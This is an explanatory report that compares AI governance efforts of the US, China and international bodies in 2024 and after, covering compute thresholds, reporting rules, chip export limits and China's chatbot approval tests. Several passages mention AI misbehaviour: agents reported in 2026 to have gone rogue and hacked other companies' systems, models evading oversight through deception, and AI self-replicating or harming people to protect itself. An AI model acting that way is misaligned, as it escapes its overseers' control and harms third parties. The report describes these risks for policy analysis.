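# AI governance initiatives of the major powers and international bodies in 2024: scope, urgency and inclusion compared

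## The initiatives of 2024 and how to compare them

AI governance is the set of laws, agreements, standards and public promises through which governments and companies try to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Before late 2022 it consisted mostly of principles. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mainly rich democracies, adopted a set in 2019. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. The European Union went further and proposed a law in April 2021, which it first drafted as a product-safety measure with duties that depended on an AI system's purpose.

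In November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that could answer questions, write essays and produce computer code. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, date the rush of government activity from that release. They explain that the technology was hard to regulate partly because one model has many uses and its developers cannot list in advance everything it can do. The people who built language models, for example, had not expected them to be so good at programming. Some abilities are also both useful and dangerous. Software that predicts how proteins fold speeds up the search for drugs, but it could also help someone develop a biological weapon. According to Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins (2024), in *Comparative Global AI Regulation*, ChatGPT surprised European policymakers, who then added a separate track of rules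 for general-purpose AI to a bill that had sorted systems by use.

By 2024, the AI that these governments wanted to regulate came from very few places. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2025), a chapter of the annual AI Index, lists 40 notable models from US institutions in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe. Companies produced nearly 90% of notable models worldwide. Computing power was similarly concentrated. In the sample used in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the United States hosted about 75% of AI supercomputer performance in March 2025 and China about 15%. The sample covers only 10–20% of the world's total, though the researchers checked the country shares against other data. Talent was somewhat less concentrated. The United States had 60% of the top AI institutions, but 47% of top-tier researchers in 2022 had earned their first degrees in China, according to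 the Paulson Institute's *Study Finds US Remains a Magnet for World’s Best and Brightest AI* (2024).

The main reason for this concentration was cost. The most expensive machine in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the Colossus cluster of Elon Musk's company xAI, had hardware worth an estimated $7 billion and drew about 300 megawatts, as much power as 250,000 American households use. Spending on that scale also attracted more investment, because bigger clusters produced better models, which brought in users. The group of leading countries has barely widened since. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea.

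Washington and Beijing could give orders directly to most of the leading developers. The EU had few such developers but could set conditions for selling in its large market. Non-dominant states, meaning those that neither host leading AI developers nor set the terms of the main agreements, had to rely on persuasion and on whatever forums would admit them. Most of these states are in the global South.

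### The instruments

The table lists the main initiatives from October 2023 to December 2024. China's binding rules on generative AI, which produces text or images, took effect just before this period, in August 2023.

| Date | Initiative | Started by | Binding? | Who belongs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | China | No | A Chinese proposal addressed to all states |
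| October 2023 | Hiroshima Process code of conduct | Group of Seven (G7) | No | G7 members and the EU; addressed to AI developers |
| October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | US President Joe Biden | Yes | US federal agencies and companies |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | United Kingdom | No | 28 countries and the EU |
| March 2024 | UN General Assembly resolution 78/265, on safe and trustworthy AI for development | United States | No | All UN members |
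| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | South Korea and the United Kingdom | No | 16 companies |
| July 2024 | UN General Assembly resolution 78/311, on capacity-building | China | No | All UN members |
| July 2024 | Continental AI Strategy | African Union | No | African Union members |
| August 2024 (in force) | EU AI Act | European Commission | Yes | EU states, and anyone who supplies AI there |
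| September 2024 (open for signature) | Framework Convention on AI | Council of Europe | Yes, for states that ratify | Council of Europe members, the EU and other states that join |
| September 2024 | Global Digital Compact | United Nations | No | All UN members |
| November 2024 | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | United States | No | Nine countries and the EU |

Only three of the twelve rows are binding, meaning that they create legal duties. Signatories to a voluntary instrument can abandon their commitments without legal penalty, because no court or agency can enforce them. An instrument's title is a poor guide to whether it is binding. *The AI Governance Arms Race* (Csernatoni, 2024) correctly classes the EU Act and the Council of Europe convention as binding law and the G7 code as a voluntary code, but it lists the American order under "frameworks and guidelines". The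 order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), is stronger than that label suggests. It instructs the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies that develop certain powerful models, under the Defense Production Act, a statute that gives the president powers over industry for national defence.

An initiative with legal force can still be weak or short-lived, however. Csernatoni points out that the Council of Europe convention lacks robust mechanisms for reporting and enforcement. President Donald Trump rescinded the previous administration's American order on 20 January 2025, as Werner (2023) noted in a later update to *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Executive Order*.

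### Two opposed complaints

Some writers in 2024 judged the initiatives as a whole too narrow, too slow and too exclusive. Csernatoni makes all three criticisms in an essay that describes the AI summits as pageantry yielding symbolic declarations. The essay warns that military AI and mass surveillance still lack enforceable rules, and that the most influential governments and companies may end up writing the rules for everyone else. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI reached a similar view on membership and enforcement in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). It wrote that "compliance rests on voluntarism" and found that 118 countries were party to none of the seven non-UN initiatives it sampled.

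Others thought that catastrophic risk already had too much attention, at the expense of harms people were already suffering, such as biased hiring software or AI-made disinformation. A poll that the Advisory Body commissioned in May 2024 gives this view some support. In it, 348 AI experts in 68 countries said how worried they were that each of a list of possible harms would become substantially more serious or widespread within 18 months. Of these experts, 78% were worried about damage to the integrity of information, while fewer than half were worried about unintended autonomous actions by AI systems, the category that included loss of human control.

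The poll is weaker evidence than it looks, though. It asked about the next 18 months, so an expert who expects loss of control in ten years would have answered "not concerned". Respondents rated how likely things were to get worse, and could not say that one harm would be far more serious than another. And 72% were worried about malicious use by non-state actors such as terrorists, which is one way a catastrophe could happen.

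Analysts also disagree about whether having so many parallel initiatives is a problem. Csernatoni sees a fragmented field in which companies can pick the guidelines that suit them. Kerry and colleagues think it is too early to consolidate. They compare the field to the internet, where traffic can take another route when one fails, and they expect some initiatives to succeed, some to survive and some to fail. The answer depends largely on whether the separate texts cover different ground or repeat the same promises, which readers can check.

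### Three yardsticks

Scope, urgency and inclusivity are vague words until they become questions that a text can answer.

Scope is the range of AI systems, actors and risks that an initiative covers, together with its exemptions. Some instruments apply to nearly all AI, and others only to frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Scope also depends on whether an instrument names specific dangers or refers only to "risks" in general, and on whether it exempts military use. A military exemption can remove some of the most dangerous applications from an otherwise broad law. Chun and colleagues report that negotiators confirmed in December 2023 that the EU Act would not cover military or defence applications.

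Urgency is how soon and how firmly an initiative acts on the gravest risks. There are four things to look for:

- a mention of catastrophic harm, meaning mass casualties or something comparable, whether through misuse of AI (a biological or cyber attack, for instance) or through loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system
- a date by which somebody must act
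- a trigger, meaning a measurable fact about a model or an event that brings a duty into play
- a consequence for anyone who ignores the duty.

A text can do well on the first and fail on the rest, because a government can warn of catastrophe in strong language without setting a trigger that makes anyone pay a penalty.

Inclusivity depends on who may join an initiative, who drafted its text and who gains from it. An initiative can easily be inclusive in one of these respects but not another. Every UN member has a vote on a General Assembly resolution, but a single government may have written the first draft. A small group may pay for capacity-building (help with skills, computing power, data and institutions) in countries that had no part in its decisions.

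The Bletchley Declaration, which governments agreed at the first AI Safety Summit, in England, is short enough to use as a first example for these questions. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) mainly covers frontier AI, along with narrower systems that could do similar harm, and lists dangers including cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. It does not explicitly include or exempt military use. It passes one of the four checks for urgency, because the signatories acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The only date is a plan to meet again in 2024, no event triggers a duty, and a government that does nothing faces no consequence.

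The answers on inclusivity are mixed. The 28 countries included Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, and New Zealand joined after the summit, in October 2024. The text expresses support for policies that could help developing countries build AI capacity, but it sets up no fund or programme. It shows which countries took part but not who drafted it.

These questions measure only what governments wrote down. They don't measure whether anyone complied, which is often the more important question for a voluntary text.

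### Training compute

In 2023 and 2024, American and European rule-makers both chose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as the trigger for legal duties. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which those duties start. Lawmakers would ideally measure how dangerous a model is, but that becomes clear only through testing, after the developer has built it, whereas the developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training begins.

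The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. The American order also counts integer operations, so a developer could not stay below its threshold by switching to whole numbers.

For language models there is a standard estimate, which the technical paper *UberWeb* (2026) uses to compare open models:

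**FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D**

N is the number of parameters, the values inside the model that training adjusts. D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The computer performs about two operations to make a prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work backwards through the model and find out how each parameter should change.

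Llama 3.1 405B, which the American company Meta released in July 2024, makes a good example because Meta published the figures. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens. So:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That matches the total in Meta's own paper. The estimate also works for GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP; *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10^23. Meta's model took about 120 times as much computation as GPT-3 had four years earlier. Its total is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP but below the 10^26 in the American order, so the model could count as exceptional under the EU's rules but not under the American order.

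In the formula, N is the number of parameters active for each token. Many newer models have a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which each token passes through only part of the network, so N can be far smaller than the total number of parameters. Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, so N includes all of its parameters.

A bigger difficulty is that outsiders often don't know N and D. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts or dataset sizes for several of their most resource-intensive models, according to the 2026 AI Index. Analysts can then estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying a cluster's peak speed by the length of the training run and by the share of that speed the chips achieve in practice. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* puts that share at 40% on average. At that rate, a cluster with a peak of 10^20 operations per second would need about 11 days to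 train Llama 3.1 405B. If the hardware is also secret, analysts guess from the model's test results.

Compute thresholds also become outdated. The 2025 AI Index estimated that the training compute of notable models doubles about every five months. A developer that kept to that trend would go from Llama 3.1 405B's total to 10^26 FLOP in about seven months, so a fixed threshold that covers only a handful of models when lawmakers set it soon covers many more, including some that may have become routine. Better methods also let smaller models catch up with larger ones, so the threshold can miss capable small models. According to the 2026 AI Index, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4 but gets comparable results on several benchmarks, thanks to more careful selection of its training data.

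## United States: reporting rules, model testing and chip export limits

The 10^26 threshold comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Congress had passed no general law on AI, so Biden relied on powers that older statutes gave the president. Most of the order instructed federal agencies on subjects such as hiring discrimination, privacy and competition, but Section 4.2 directed the Secretary of Commerce to require information from private companies.

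### What developers had to report

The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law from 1950 that lets the government survey companies about what they make. Section 4.2 used this power to "ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defence, and gave the Secretary 90 days to begin.

The duty fell on companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to develop one. Such a model learns from broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters and works in many contexts. It also performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or someone could easily modify it to do so. The order gives three examples of those tasks:

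- making it much easier for non-experts to design, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyber attacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically
- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

The last example is loss of control, which the order treats as a national security problem alongside weapons. A model met the definition even if its developer added safeguards against dangerous use.

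Companies had to keep the government informed about their current and planned training, including how they protected it against sophisticated attackers. They had to report who held their models' weights (the trained parameters, which are all a thief needs to run a copy) and how the company secured them. They also had to share the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws.

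The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, had 270 days to write guidance for those tests. Until then, companies had to report the results of "any" tests they had run on four subjects: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and the model's ability to replicate itself or spread. Section 4.2 did not require companies to run such tests, so a company that had run none had no results to report.

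Owners of large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power, even if they did not develop AI themselves. The order set interim thresholds for models and clusters, which Commerce could later replace.

| What triggered a report | Interim threshold | For scale |
|---|---|---|
| Any model | More than 10^26 operations in training | About 2.6 times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B |
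| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations in training | About a third of the compute of GPT-3 |
| A computing cluster in one data centre, with links faster than 100 gigabits per second | 10^20 operations per second at peak | Enough to reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days, at 40% of peak speed |

The biological threshold is a thousand times lower because models trained on genetic or protein sequences are usually much smaller than chatbots, and a small one might still help someone design a pathogen.

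Section 4.2 also directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign person who used their machines to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to check their customers' identities.

Section 4.2 did not require companies to get a licence before releasing a model, or give the government power to block a release. A company could have reported that its model gave real help with biological weapons and still released it the next day without violating this section.

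In September 2024 Commerce tried to make the reporting duty more durable. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) proposed writing it into federal regulations. According to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, companies would report every quarter on their plans for the next six months and then answer follow-up questions. The proposal kept the 10^26 threshold for models but raised the networking speed threshold for clusters to 300 gigabits per second. Another law firm, Hinckley Allen, warned that companies risked civil and criminal penalties if they failed to comply. The bureau had not finalized the rule when Biden left office.

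The best argument for this approach is that it would have told the government about large training runs while they were still being planned, and the bureau expected the rule to affect only a small number of well-resourced companies. However, the rule relied on the Defense Production Act, which exists to secure supplies for national defence, and it was doubtful whether the act covered test results for commercial chatbots. No court settled the question before the order ended. Officials who received an alarming report could also do little except contact the company.

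### Testing by agreement

Commerce also set up a US AI Safety Institute within NIST to test advanced models and study their risks. The institute, which later convened an international network of similar bodies, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models from each company before and after their public release and work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. Jackson (2024) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the agreements were not legally binding.

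Biden's National Security Memorandum of 24 October 2024 made this arrangement part of national security policy. *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes a senior official who called the memorandum a "formal charter" for the institute. The memorandum, reproduced in the AGORA policy archive as *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), made the institute the main contact for developers and gave it 180 days to pursue voluntary testing of at least two frontier models before their release. The tests were to cover whether a model could help with cyber attacks or with biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious behaviour autonomously, or automate the development of other models with such abilities.

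Some tests need classified information that neither the companies nor the institute should hold, so the memorandum divided the work.

| Risk | Unclassified testing | Classified testing |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack | AI Safety Institute | National Security Agency, with a rapid testing capability due in 120 days |
| Nuclear and radiological | Department of Energy | Department of Energy, with a first evaluation of a frontier model due in 180 days |
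| Chemical and biological | AI Safety Institute | Energy, Homeland Security and the institute, with a joint plan due in 210 days |
| Autonomous behaviour | AI Safety Institute | None specified |

Under the memorandum, Homeland Security was to supply expertise and help write the plan, while Energy was to set up a pilot project with facilities for the classified tests. *Memorandum Outlines U.S. Government’s Role in AI Development* (Parrish, Thomas and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2024) suggests a larger role for Homeland Security, describing it as the department in charge of chemical and biological threats, in coordination with others.

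If the institute found that a model could significantly harm public safety, the memorandum directed it only to tell the developer and recommend a remedy.

Voluntary testing has a practical advantage over reporting, because government scientists can examine the model themselves instead of reading the developer's account of it. They also have knowledge of nuclear weapons that no company should have. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, argued that testing would speed up the government's own use of AI, since officials hesitate to adopt tools whose reliability they doubt. But testing would apply only to companies that agreed to it, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the 2024 agreements did not include all frontier developers or provide for public transparency about the tests.

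Civil liberties groups objected to the memorandum's rules for how security agencies themselves use AI. Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union told FedScoop that the agencies "must not be left to police themselves" (*AI national security memo aims to avoid U.S. ‘squandering’ its lead*). A companion framework prohibited some uses and required agencies to keep inventories of high-impact AI systems. But security agencies, unlike civilian ones, did not have to publish their inventories, and their chief AI officers could waive risk controls that would seriously impede critical operations.

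### Chip export limits

Export controls are a form of AI governance that acts on other states, whereas reporting rules and testing agreements are aimed at companies. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the chips used to train frontier models, and American export law covers many of those chips even when they are made abroad. Washington can therefore influence which countries can train large models, without needing their consent.

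In October 2022 Commerce began requiring licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips and the equipment to make advanced chips. The chip rule applied to products that exceeded limits on both processing performance and the speed at which chips exchange data. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for the Chinese market with slower connections. In October 2023 Commerce dropped the connection-speed test, which brought both products under the controls. It also extended licensing to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies and to more than 40 other countries, so that buyers could not route orders through those countries.

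The year between the two rules mattered because Chinese companies could still legally buy H800 chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 of these chips to train its V3 model, which it released in December 2024 and which performed about as well as leading American models on many tests.

According to CSIS, the government first justified the controls by citing China's military use of advanced chips, especially for weapons of mass destruction. Some allies thought this did not fully explain the reversal of 25 years of trade policy. In CSIS's view, the 2024 memorandum gave the larger, previously mostly unstated reason, which was that the United States regarded leadership in frontier AI as strategically critical.

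In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, Commerce went much further and announced worldwide limits in its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule. It sorted countries into three tiers:

- The United States and 18 close partners, including Japan, the United Kingdom and Germany, could buy chips with few restrictions.
- Most other countries, including India, Brazil, Kenya and Poland, faced a national cap of roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027. Small orders did not count towards it, and trusted data-centre operators could apply for separate allowances.
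- China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes remained almost entirely shut out.

The rule also controlled exports of closed models' weights if the models were trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the executive order.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, Commerce announced that it would rescind it. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* attributes the decision to an order from President Donald Trump. The department argued that the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The earlier controls on China stayed, but Trump loosened them in December 2025 by agreeing to let Nvidia sell its more powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. The US government would take 25% of the proceeds.

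Supporters of export controls have a good practical case. Unlike software or ideas, chips are physical objects that a government can count, and they come from a handful of suppliers. The controls also carry penalties, which the testing agreements do not. For people worried about catastrophic misuse, they offer a way to slow developers whom American officials can't inspect.

As a safety measure, the chip export limits are flawed because they depend on where a buyer is and hardly at all on what it does. The cap applied to a developer in Brazil however careful it was, but not to a careless one in a favoured country. The controls also give China a reason to build its own chip industry. Countries in the middle tier had no part in the decision. The United States had sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution on AI for development in March 2024, but ten months later it placed most UN members under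 a cap.

### Revocation in January 2025

Executive Order 14110 lasted less than 15 months. Trump revoked it within hours of taking office on 20 January 2025, through an order titled "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions". The main weakness of governing by executive order was that a new president could undo it so quickly. The reporting rule was still a proposal at that point. A final rule would have taken longer to undo, because an agency normally has to propose a repeal and consider public comments.

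In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece for the Harvard Kennedy School, saw the change as a move away from long-term risk and public accountability and towards speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, called it a continuation of the institute's core mission. MacKenzie has the better evidence on the institute's work, since the center stayed inside NIST and remained industry's main government contact for testing, according to NIST (2025). But Carvao is right about the wider policy, because by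 then no American company had a federal duty to report anything about a frontier model's dangers.

### Executive Order 14409

The administration's position changed in 2026, as new models became much better at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which Trump signed on 2 June, still rejects "overly burdensome regulation" in its opening paragraph but accepts that advanced AI creates new national security problems.

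The order gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and a voluntary framework for early access. The process would include a threshold above which the director of the National Security Agency would designate a model a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a developer could ask whether an unfinished model met the threshold and, if it did, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The government would help choose those partners.

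The Treasury was also to form a clearinghouse where agencies and companies would find software vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs. Section 3 states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, confirms that participating developers keep control over the public release date.

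This approach fixes one fault of Biden's order, its reliance on training compute. A test of cyber ability measures the danger more directly and should catch a small but capable model. The National Security Agency also knows far more about cyber attacks than the Commerce Department does.

But the new order covers much less. It tests only for cyber capabilities, so a model could be dangerous in biology or able to evade human control without coming near the threshold. Because the benchmarks are classified, outsiders can't check whether the threshold is sensible. The Congressional Research Service says the scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks. It also warns that a government store of sensitive model details could attract attackers, and notes that the order came with no new money.

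Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each called the order an important step, Fortune (2026) reported. Industry representatives had argued that a longer review would slow their releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. WilmerHale expects that parts of the voluntary scheme may eventually appear in government contracts, which would make them harder to refuse.

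According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. This went further than anything provided for in section 4.2 of Biden's order or section 3 of Trump's. Companies deciding whether to cooperate now have less reason to be reassured by the word "voluntary", and they can't easily predict when officials will step in. A law could set out when the government may stop a model and how a developer may appeal. Members of Congress have proposed mandatory testing before release, but it had not been enacted as of July 2026.

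### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

During the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic reported that some of their AI agents had gone rogue and hacked into other companies' systems. On 29 September Trump and a group of technology executives agreed on a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*, describes four layers of control that the document asks of each company:

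- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an external auditor that makes an independent assessment of them
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports.

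The accord therefore covers more dangers than Executive Order 14409. These include a form of loss of control, since one of the accord's aims is that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

The accord is not legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding", and the companies it addresses had a large part in writing it. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) summarises press reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had the idea and circulated the draft. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and administration officials helped shape it. The chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the White House lunch where executives agreed on the text, but neither company signed.

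The original text had no timetable or penalties. On 3 December 2026 the administration's AI task force and six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed on dates, which are listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls, but there is no deadline for the auditor to finish any work. By 31 January 2027 each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. According to the White House statement quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post), the companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

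Zuckerberg defended the accord as a start that the whole industry could accept, and his argument has some merit. The accord produced dated commitments from six companies within about two months, while the reporting rule Commerce proposed in 2024 never took effect. External auditors may also find problems that a company's own staff have missed or would rather not raise.

The audits have serious limits, though. Auditors check whether a company's controls work as the company intended, so a developer with weak controls could pass. Zuckerberg said auditors would report to company boards, so the government and the public would depend on what the companies choose to disclose. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who audits the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter requirements, but the question is fair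 because companies will choose and pay their own auditors. The accord also sets no penalty for missing a deadline.

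## China: domestic rules and an appeal to developing countries

In 2024 China had binding rules on AI at home and promoted voluntary principles abroad. The domestic rules let officials stop a company from offering a chatbot to the public, which section 4.2 of Biden's order did not allow American officials to do. The voluntary principles mainly concerned who may build AI and who sets its rules, and China addressed them above all to developing countries.

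### The Interim Measures on generative AI

In July 2023, seven Chinese agencies led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023, English translation in AGORA). Their 24 articles apply to anyone who offers the public in mainland China a service that generates text, images, audio, video or other content. Companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public are exempt.

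This exemption matters for catastrophic risk because a company could train a dangerous model and use it only internally without coming under the Measures. Unlike the American reporting duty, the Chinese duties begin only when a service reaches the public. The Measures also have no compute threshold, so a small chatbot may need the same approval as a frontier model.

Under Article 17, providers must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator if their service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". Officials have interpreted this phrase broadly enough to include most public chatbots. The article does not mention a licence, but the filing works like one because companies wait for the regulator's approval before they launch.

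The content duties combine censorship with consumer protection. Providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and keep their services from producing material that incites subversion or separatism or harms the nation's image. They must also take steps against discrimination, respect privacy and intellectual property, and try to make answers more accurate. A draft from April 2023 would have required generated content to be true and accurate, which no language model could guarantee. The final version requires only "effective measures" to improve accuracy, and several of its articles promote the industry's growth.

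The Measures don't explain how to carry out an assessment. The national cybersecurity standards committee, known as TC260, filled that gap in February 2024 with a technical document that has numerical pass marks. A service goes through roughly these steps:

1. The provider chooses a model. If it builds on another company's model, that model must already have gone through filing.
2. It samples each source of training data and rejects any source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or "unhealthy". Reviewers then check at least 4,000 random items from the whole collection, and at least 96% must pass.
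3. It prepares a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions.
4. It puts at least 1,000 of those questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. In separate tests, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer.
5. It submits the results to the regulator's provincial office, which reviews them and passes the application to the national office.

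The 5% limit on unnecessary refusals stops a company from passing by making its chatbot avoid politics altogether. By the end of 2024 the regulator had approved 302 services, 238 of them that year. The technical document later became the basis of a national standard, according to the translators' note in *Cybersecurity Technology*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

After launch, providers must label generated images and video, run a complaints system, and stop and report any illegal content they find. They must also explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors on request. According to *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024), the technical document requires providers to suspend a user who enters illegal or unhealthy material three times in a row or five times in a day.

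Penalties come mostly from older laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Where those laws set no penalty, officials can issue warnings, order corrections and suspend a service. They can also order the blocking of foreign services that break the rules.

The Measures therefore have a clear trigger and a real consequence, which most 2024 instruments lacked. But the pass marks mainly cover what a chatbot says, so a model could meet all of them and still be good at finding software flaws.

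### The AI Safety Governance Framework

In September 2024, TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* to put China's Global AI Governance Initiative into practice. The framework covers a wider range of risks, which it divides into those inherent in the technology and those that come from its use.

| Source of risk | Examples |
|---|---|
| Models and algorithms | Bias, unexplained decisions, false output, theft of a model |
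| Data | Illegal collection, poisoned training data, leaks |
| AI systems | Software flaws, attacks on computing infrastructure, interrupted supply chains |
| Use online | False content, leaks of confidential information, automated cyber attacks |
| Use in the physical world | Crime, accidents in critical industries, help with nuclear, biological or chemical weapons |
| Effects on thinking | Narrow information diets, manipulation of public opinion |
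| Ethics | Discrimination, disruption of the social order, future loss of control |

The entry on supply chains lists other countries' export restrictions as a safety risk because they could cut developers off from chips and software, though American officials would classify them as a safety measure.

TC260 lists loss of control last, as a possible future risk in which AI acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and tries to take power from people. The committee also suggests registering systems whose computing and reasoning abilities pass "a certain threshold", but it does not give a number.

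In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control in version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025. Anyone can download and modify these models, so criminals can remove their safeguards. The new version also includes a principle on preventing loss of control and suggests grading risks by where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, reports in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* that the revision has technical recommendations for each stage of a system's life.

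Neither version is legally binding, and neither sets a deadline or a penalty. They may still matter more than an ordinary set of principles, because TC260 also writes the standards that companies follow when they apply for approval. Sheehan and Singer describe version 2.0 as a standards roadmap. If the committee turned its concern about loss of control into a test with a pass mark, the regulator could enforce it through the existing filing system.

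### What officials and scientists have said about extreme risk

Chinese officials usually talk about keeping AI under control and seldom mention catastrophe. Wang Yi, the foreign minister, said in September 2024 that China was "making sure that AI is always under human control" (Wang 2024, *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide*). President Xi Jinping used similar words in July 2026, promising AI that is safe, reliable and controllable. China also signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledges that AI could cause catastrophic harm.

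Scientists have been much blunter. Wasil and Durgin collected public statements from both countries and found Chinese experts discussing the same dangers as American ones:

- Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that the default result of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would "inevitably be catastrophic".
- Fang Bingxing, a cybersecurity specialist at Guangzhou University, warned of AI systems that harm people in order to protect themselves.
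- Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences wondered why a superintelligence should treat humans any better than humans treat ants.
- Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University signed a joint statement with Western scientists that warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes".

This collection does not show how common such views are, because Wasil and Durgin searched for terms such as "existential risk" and chose statements that acknowledged extreme dangers. They would therefore have missed most experts who doubt those dangers. They describe the Chinese scholars who worry about existential risk as an influential minority.

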